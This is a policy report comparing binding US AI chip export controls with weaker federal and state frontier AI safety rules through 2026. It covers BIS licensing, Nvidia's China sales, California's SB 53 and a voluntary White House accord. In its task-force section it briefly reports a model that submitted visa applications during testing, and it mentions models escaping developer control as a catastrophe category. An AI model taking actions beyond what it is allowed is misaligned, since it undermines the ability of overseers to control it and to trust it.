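# Why US chip export controls became binding while frontier AI safety rules stalled

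## What is being compared, and what would count as binding?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Developers use thousands of these chips to train and run AI models, and anyone who ships them to China without permission risks a fine, the loss of the right to export and, in serious cases, prison. The federal government has done much less to regulate the models themselves. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law setting safety requirements for frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), and only a few states have passed safety laws. Explaining why the government went so much further on chips requires a clear idea of what each kind of rule does, and an understanding of American law and politics as well as AI.

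### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and it sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The process starts with BIS's Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology, which gives each entry a number, a technical description and a reason for control (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Listing an item does not by itself stop its sale. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the destination, so the same chip can go freely to one country and need a licence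 for another. BIS can also control sales by customer or purpose. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and a seller may need a licence to send them even goods that are not on the Control List. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

A seller who needs a licence has to apply and wait. Under *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers licensing, BIS has nine days to ask for more information, approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, or pass the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and BIS takes silence as no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a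 more senior committee, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The whole process should take at most 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant or checking on the foreign buyer. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the president has no deadline.

Before refusing a licence, BIS writes to the applicant with the legal basis for refusing and, as far as security allows, its reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. If BIS grants a licence, it can attach conditions and can revoke the licence without notice.

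For this comparison, the important feature of a licence requirement is that it makes a sale illegal until BIS approves it, without officials having to prove to a court beforehand that the shipment would do harm. This leaves much to the judgement of a few people. *Export Controls* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 37,943 licence applications processed in 2023, 53% more than in 2013. The arm of BIS that handles them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Defense Department officials also told the auditors that BIS had dropped conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases, and said that the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or were irrelevant to the sale.

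Criminal and civil penalties back the licence requirement. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. Civil penalties do not require willfulness, and BIS's *Penalties* puts the maximum, as of January 2025, at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For chips, the second figure is the one that matters. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026). The charges have not been proven. The civil maximum for a single sale of $300 million would be $600 million.

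BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges. The violator may then take no part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not take part in one with it. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. For a company that depends on sales abroad, losing export privileges may well be worse than a fine.

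### Control beyond the border, and inside it

An ordinary export rule covers goods that leave the United States. Such a rule would miss most of the AI chip trade, because American firms such as Nvidia design the chips but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a chip can go straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States.

The EAR deals with this in two ways, both set out in BIS's *Part 734*. The first depends on what a foreign product contains. If controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value (10% for a few heavily restricted destinations), the product falls under the EAR, and for some sensitive goods any American content is enough. The second, which the chip controls have relied on far more, is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how the product was made.

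The foreign direct product rule has two conditions. The first is met if the product is the direct result of certain American technology or software, such as chip design software. It is also met if the product comes from a factory where the plant itself, or an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is the direct result of American technology. Nearly every leading chip factory depends on some American machines or software, so this condition is easy to meet. The second condition concerns the destination or the customer, and usually depends on what the seller knows about where the goods will end up. A product that meets both conditions falls under the EAR, and the seller then has to work out whether it needs a licence, much as a US exporter would.

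BIS used the rule in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei then came under US export controls. BIS's August 2026 version of the regulation contains eleven families of such rules, including one for advanced chips and others for spacecraft parts and Iran.

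Another covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, when a developer produces them abroad on controlled chips. It is left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that introduced controls on model weights. The Congressional Research Service lists that rule among the measures the second Trump administration rescinded in 2025. The words were still in the regulation well over a year later, so the printed text is not a reliable guide to what BIS enforces.

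Export law also applies inside the United States. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the country. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. If an American chip designer would need a licence to send a technical file to China, it also needs one to show the file to a Chinese engineer in its own office, unless the engineer has become a US citizen or permanent resident. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4% of its total, and some 44% of them concerned Chinese nationals. Large exceptions cover published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Even so, this is the part of export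 control closest to domestic regulation, because it governs who may have access to a company's own technology.

### What a frontier AI safety rule could require

Chip export controls limit who can get computing power, but they do not require American developers to test their models or disclose the results. Some writers nevertheless treat them as the American way of regulating AI. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) described the AI Diffusion Rule this way before the administration dropped it, and contrasted the rule with the European Union's AI law, which sorts uses of AI by risk and does not target particular countries.

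In this report, a frontier AI safety rule is any requirement that developers test, report on, secure or withhold frontier models because of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical computer systems or loss of human control over a model.

The lightest safety rule is a duty to report. A developer might have to tell the government that it is training a model above a certain size, usually measured by the computation used in training, and describe its safety precautions. Incident disclosure is a narrower reporting duty that applies after something goes wrong, such as the theft of the model's weights or serious harm caused by the model. A testing rule goes further by requiring the developer to check for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps with outside examiners. None of these rules necessarily stops a company from releasing a model that tests badly. To do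 that, the government needs either a licensing system, under which the developer must have permission before it trains or releases a model, or the power to block or withdraw a particular release. Licensing most resembles the export licence, because both prohibit an activity until an official approves it.

The source of such a rule also matters. Congress can pass a statute, which can create new duties and penalties and lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A federal agency can issue a rule, but only within the powers a statute has given it. The president can sign an executive order, which directs federal departments and can compel private companies only where an existing law allows. President Biden's 2023 order, for instance, demanded reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information from industry. The next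 president can cancel such an order with a signature. States can pass their own laws, as some have, but Congress can preempt them by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter. Companies can also make voluntary commitments, such as testing their models before release, but they can mostly revise or abandon these when they choose.

The comparison is imperfect because chip controls restrict sales abroad, while safety rules restrict development and release at home. A true counterpart to a frontier safety rule would limit the chips Nvidia may design or sell to American customers, which the chip controls do not do.

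### Four tests of "binding"

In this report, a rule is binding if it has legal force, carries penalties, changes what companies do, and does so even when they object. A rule can meet some of these four tests and fail others.

Legal force means the government can compel a company to comply. Voluntary commitments fail this test, and so does a rule that is still in print but that the government has disowned, like the leftover paragraph on model weights.

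This report judges penalties by how much a violator stands to lose compared with what it stands to gain. A fixed fine that would ruin a small exporter may be a minor expense for a large chip or AI company, so it matters that the maximum civil penalty for export violations rises with the size of the sale. It also matters whether penalties are enforced. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty over sales made between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. A law that no one has yet enforced therefore rates lower on penalties, even if it looks severe.

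Changed behaviour is harder to judge, since it requires a guess at what companies would have done anyway. A law that requires developers to publish safety policies they already publish can change very little, even with full legal force and heavy penalties. A rule can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia produced versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the links between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule changed what Nvidia sold but did not keep capable chips out of China, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. The rule still passes the test used here, which is whether companies changed what they do, not whether the policy succeeded.

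The last test is whether a rule survives company opposition. This test is informative only where companies have fought a rule, whether to block it before it passed, weaken it, or get it withdrawn later. Why a rule ended also matters. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. If the requirement was lifted as part of a trade between the two governments, its end is weak evidence about the power of the software companies.

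Five explanations for the contrast between chip controls and safety rules need weighing against these tests:

- The costs of safety rules would fall on a few well-organised AI companies while the benefits would be spread thinly over the whole public, which gives the opponents more reason to fight than the supporters.
- BIS already had a statute that let it restrict chip exports without going back to Congress, whereas no agency had a comparable power over the safety of AI models.
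- Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, so a rule that rests on national security is harder for companies to overturn than an ordinary domestic regulation.
- Chip controls are aimed at China, a rival that politicians of both parties can name, while safety rules guard against accidents and misuse with no single enemy behind them.
- A chip is a physical object with a measurable performance, which makes it easier to write a rule for than an AI model whose dangers may be hard to define or detect.

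## How binding have the chip export controls been since 2022?

The chip controls have mostly been binding, as all five explanations assume, though less steadily than the word "ban" suggests. From 2022 to 2024 BIS kept tightening the rules, and Nvidia kept designing chips that only just complied. Since 2025 the US government has stopped sales of one of those chips to China, allowed them again in exchange for a share of the proceeds, and then approved a much more powerful chip, which the Chinese government has mostly kept out of the country.

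### Tighter rules and slower chips, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, without first asking for public comment. The first Trump administration had mostly aimed its controls at named Chinese companies such as Huawei, whereas the 2022 controls covered the whole country. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) attributes the change to officials' growing awareness that progress in AI depended on computing power. Japan and the Netherlands, the only other countries that produce advanced chipmaking tools, imposed similar controls soon afterwards.

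The new controls had legal force from the start and carried the usual penalties of export law, but they changed what Nvidia sold in China only narrowly. The A800 and H800 differed from the chips they replaced mainly in having slower links between chips, and link speed matters most when thousands of chips train a single model together.

In October 2023, BIS began judging chips by their total processing power and performance density (roughly, processing power per unit of area), so slowing a chip's links no longer kept it outside the controls. This brought the A800 and H800 under control. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also extended the controls to Chinese chip designers that use American design software, which observers took as an attempt to stop them from sending their designs to factories in Taiwan. In November 2023, Nvidia announced new chips for China. The most important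 was the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suited it better to running finished models than to training new ones.

China legally imported around a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024, according to reports cited by AI Frontiers. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, would make only 200,000 AI chips in all of 2025, according to congressional testimony by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but the controls seem to have changed the quality of the chips China bought much more than the number.

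In December 2024 BIS imposed countrywide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, and on more of the equipment for making and packaging chips. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, so that the memory controls applied to South Korean firms operating in China, and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

This round also had gaps. BIS did not list ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make its own high-bandwidth memory, so the company could keep buying American equipment. Chinese customers could also still get the restricted memory by buying H20s, which contained it. The Congressional Research Service adds that BIS takes a while to prepare new controls, so Chinese firms that see them coming can stockpile. Terms set by China's competition regulator in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers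 buy a year's supply of its processors.

### A worldwide rule that never took hold

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Chips could reach China through other countries, and Chinese firms could rent computing power in data centres abroad, so BIS set out to require licences for sales to most of the world. The United States and 18 close partners were exempt. BIS would normally refuse licences for sales to China, Russia and North Korea. For most other countries, it would normally approve sales to data centres it had vetted, subject to a cap on the total computing power each company could place in each country.

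In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had both protested against it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the clearest case of a chip rule failing to survive company opposition, although the new administration wanted to promote American AI exports and might have dropped the rule anyway. The rule would also have limited sales to friendly countries, so it threatened the chip business much more than a rule about China alone.

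BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including its entry for model weights, until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that until then it was unclear whether the parts that restated older BIS guidance still applied.

### The H20, stopped in April and licensed in August

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for Chinese customers and could not simply sell it elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplier commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in that quarter before the notice arrived, about a tenth of its revenue, and another $2.5 billion in H20 sales that it could not ship afterwards. It expected to lose roughly $8 billion more in sales the following quarter.

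Nvidia's write-down is the best single piece of evidence that the controls bind. Cadence's illegal sales to a Chinese military university cost it about $213 million in penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nvidia broke no rule, but obeying the new requirement cost it about twenty times as much. Nvidia could afford the loss, since it still made a net profit of $18.8 billion that quarter and its full-year revenue rose by 65%.

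The stop lasted about four months. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said these terms might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids federal taxes on exports, and with ECRA, which forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licences. Some former officials objected that Washington was now bargaining with China over national security controls, which it had refused to do in the past.

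The new licences brought in very little money. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in a single quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, according to Fortune (2025). *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, put H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million. The government's 15% share of that would be about $9 million.

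By then the main obstacle seems to have been the Chinese government. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 China's competition regulator announced that Nvidia had violated terms the regulator set in 2020. American rules can explain the H20 sales Nvidia lost between April and August, but much less of the sales it lost afterwards.

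Figures for Nvidia's whole China business are harder to interpret, because a customer's billing address is a poor guide to where the chips end up. In the quarter after the H20 stop, sales billed to China fell to $2.8 billion from $3.7 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported. Sales billed to Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion, and Nvidia says it almost always ships those products elsewhere. This is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

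### The H200 and the 25% tariff

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 is an improved version of the H100, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put under export controls in 2022. The decision followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a BIS statement, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, justified the decision by saying that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

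The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now judges applications case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200. Previously it worked from a "presumption of denial", refusing unless an applicant could persuade it otherwise. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect to be refused.

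The conditions are fairly demanding on paper. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that organisations under US restrictions cannot use the chips remotely.

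BIS kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips and for Chinese companies' sites outside China. So a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. The restriction on more powerful chips matters more, because it kept Nvidia's main product, Blackwell, off the Chinese market. Blackwell is the generation after the H200 and already brought in most of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

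The government collects its 25% through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips sold to China would not normally pass through the United States. But the easier policy covers only exports from the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave. Nvidia therefore has to import them first and pay the tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the government introduced this tariff alongside the rule, for chips with the same performance thresholds. An import tariff avoids, at least in form, both of the legal problems with the H20 deal.

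Nvidia received a licence to sell small amounts of chips to China in February 2026 but had earned nothing from it by the time of its annual report. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first chips had shipped by late August. At that point Nvidia was forecasting $108 billion of revenue for the next quarter and assuming that none of it would come from AI processors sold to Chinese data centres. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, about 2% of the forecast total, and stopped. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Kress, by then interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it would last.

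Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. White House adviser David Sacks was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Several large internet companies still received about 10,000 of the chips each. In November, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, a fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the number is too high. In any case, US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Chinese policy, rather than US controls, was holding these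 chips up.

American rules therefore explain only part of Nvidia's lost sales, though the effects of the two governments' policies are hard to separate completely. Some critics argue that the export controls pushed China to develop its own chips. But China's national plan for a world-leading chip industry dates from 2014, well before the controls, so Beijing would probably have favoured domestic suppliers to some extent anyway.

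### What got through anyway

Smuggled chips are hard to count, and most of the evidence comes from individual cases. One is an October 2026 arrest over more than $300 million worth of servers. Another, made public the day Trump announced the H200 decision, involved $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the technology vendor Introl. At normal prices, that would be several thousand chips. AI Frontiers argues that the total is probably significant because so many small schemes are in the news. That seems fair, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the total, and prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who get caught.

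The largest known figure is for non-Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers reports that until 2024 a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC. That is ten times what Lutnick expected Huawei to produce in 2025. BIS had extended its rules in 2020 to cover foreign factories making chips for Huawei, so the rules clearly applied to these sales, but nobody stopped them in time.

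Chinese companies have also been able to use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted this, but the administration dropped it, and the gap stayed open until a new interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, or about 570 chips at the top of the range that the January rule covers. The new rule also brings back part of the Diffusion Rule by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

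*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that BIS issued the rule but that it was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang. Nobody yet knows how much the rule will change. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

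AI Frontiers found that by mid-2025 American policy had badly held back China's chipmaking but had done little to hold back its AI models, which scored about as well as American ones on standard tests. The policy may have made it harder to run those models for large numbers of users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. But media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting idle. That is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, unless the chips were in data centres too badly run to use them well.

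The evidence on chipmaking is stronger, but it mostly concerns limits on chipmaking tools that began before 2022. The chipmaker SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest circuits, in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC might otherwise have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. If so, some of the damage to Chinese computing comes from those earlier limits rather than from the rules on what Nvidia could sell.

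Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical of the controls overall. It describes enforcement as leaky, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets, and argues that developers like DeepSeek can make up for weaker hardware with more efficient methods. Smuggling would make the rules less binding, but efficiency gains do not, since a company that redesigns its software because it cannot buy the chips it wants has still changed its behaviour. The paper also criticises Washington for changing policy so often that allies cannot plan around it, a criticism supported by the events of 2025.

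### Binding on companies, negotiable for the president

From 2022 to 2024 the controls met all four tests, though the third only with some reservations. BIS tightened them twice, and the companies that lost business did not get either change reversed. Nvidia brought out new chips for China after the 2022 and 2023 rules, but it kept a large legal market there, and the shell company's purchases from TSMC show that a determined buyer could evade the rules on a huge scale.

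The record for 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. The law and the penalties were still in place, Nvidia still could not sell its best chips in China, and the April 2025 stop on the H20 hurt the company more than anything BIS had done before. But the government became more willing to make deals. Besides the H20 and H200 decisions, BIS reportedly held back other measures against China during tariff talks, according to the Congressional Research Service. These deals are partly a sign that the controls had real force, because China would hardly have bargained over rules that did it no harm, and Huang would not have spent months lobbying against them. They also show how much depends on the president. The law lets officials stop a company's sales with a single notice and reverse that decision almost as easily. The controls have been binding throughout for Nvidia's newest chips, but since August 2025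 they have worked more like a toll on the H20 and H200 that the government can raise, lower or waive.

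## How far have federal and state AI safety rules got?

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no frontier AI safety rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding laws, though these impose fairly light duties. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has also pressed AI companies to let outsiders check their models, but mostly through non-binding agreements.

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, showed only one enacted law in mid-June 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The federal government came closest to a frontier safety rule when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand reports, but President Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day back in office.

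### State laws built on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of these models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, probably only a handful of companies.

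Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and to which a model materially contributed, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments for the model. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

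The developer must report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Only the state attorney general can sue for violations, which carry fines of up to $1 million each.

New York's RAISE Act also applies to large frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet binding.

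Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to get state permission before releasing a model.

SB 53 clearly has legal force, the first test of a binding rule, but it does less well on penalties. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold, and much less for the largest developers. Fines for several violations could add up, but unlike the maximum penalty for an illegal chip export, they don't grow with what the company gained.

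It is harder to tell whether the law has changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before California required them. The main changes are that California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, and that companies must report incidents to a state office. But each company still writes its own framework, and can later weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law's effect still depends partly on how California implements it, and in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect those choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

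In September 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, a group of organisations wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether AI companies were keeping their own safety commitments. The letter's signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They were lobbying for stricter rules, so they had reason to stress the gaps, but they identified a real weakness in disclosure laws, since a company's report on itself is only useful if someone can check it.

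### Washington's attempts to override the states

State laws have also faced opposition from Washington. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). The vote is weaker evidence of support for frontier safety rules than the margin suggests, because the moratorium also covered state laws on matters such as child safety and consumer protection. A senator could vote to protect those laws without caring about catastrophic risk.

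Supporters of preemption tried again with that autumn's defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Contrary to some headlines, the order did not override state laws. An executive order cannot do that by itself, as LawAI, a legal research institute, explains.

The order therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, it directed the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states whose AI laws the department judged burdensome. The funding comes from a $42.5 billion programme to expand high-speed internet access, and the restriction covers only money not meant for building the networks. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission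 to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI.

The FTC's statement seems to have done little to preempt state AI laws. According to Tech Policy Press, it took a fairly aggressive view of the agency's own power to regulate AI models under the deception rules, but did not seriously argue that federal law generally frees companies from state AI laws. That is an odd result for an order meant to reduce regulation. Without a court ruling or an act of Congress, developers still have to comply with SB 53.

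The White House followed the order with recommendations for legislation in March 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places both in a wider effort to remove obstacles to AI development and stay ahead of China. By then the only frontier safety laws in the US were state laws, and the administration mainly sought to get rid of them.

### Pressure without a legal duty

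The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards among officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a 30-day review of frontier models before release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies early access to their most capable models for cyber operations. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. The White House also denied in a fact sheet that the order involved any mandatory licensing or permitting, according to The Blaze's *Is China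 so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the order.

On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Its official name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies agreed to four steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

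Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. The accord leaves room for later regulation, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". On the same day, however, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or back calls for guardrails.

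Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee AI policy. The name uses his new preferred term for AI. An executive order signed on the day of the accord told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

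The task force's first action sounded much more like regulation than the accord did. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. In response, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

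Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October at a meeting that did not discuss any new laws or rules. Members decided to ask the president's science advisers to study the dangers of AI and write them up. One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, took on building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The charter gives the task force 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

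On 3 December the task force and the six companies added dates to the accord. By 31 December each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

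The December deadline has no legal force of its own. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, the news outlet that first reported the dates, as calling the accord "nonbinding". A company could apparently meet the deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

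Other laws could still give the pledges some force indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that it had hired an auditor, the FTC might treat that as deception. SB 53 offers a more direct route, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote the audit pledge into its framework, California could fine it for failing to carry out the audit. The state law that the White House wanted to override could therefore be the best means of enforcing the White House's own accord. But this would work only for companies that choose to add the pledge to their frameworks, and only while they keep it there.

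Companies may have reasons other than the law to go along with voluntary reviews. On 12 June, ten days after the order on those reviews, the government used export law to issue an order to Anthropic about its models, so companies knew that officials had other tools. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already wait for approval that the June order does not require.

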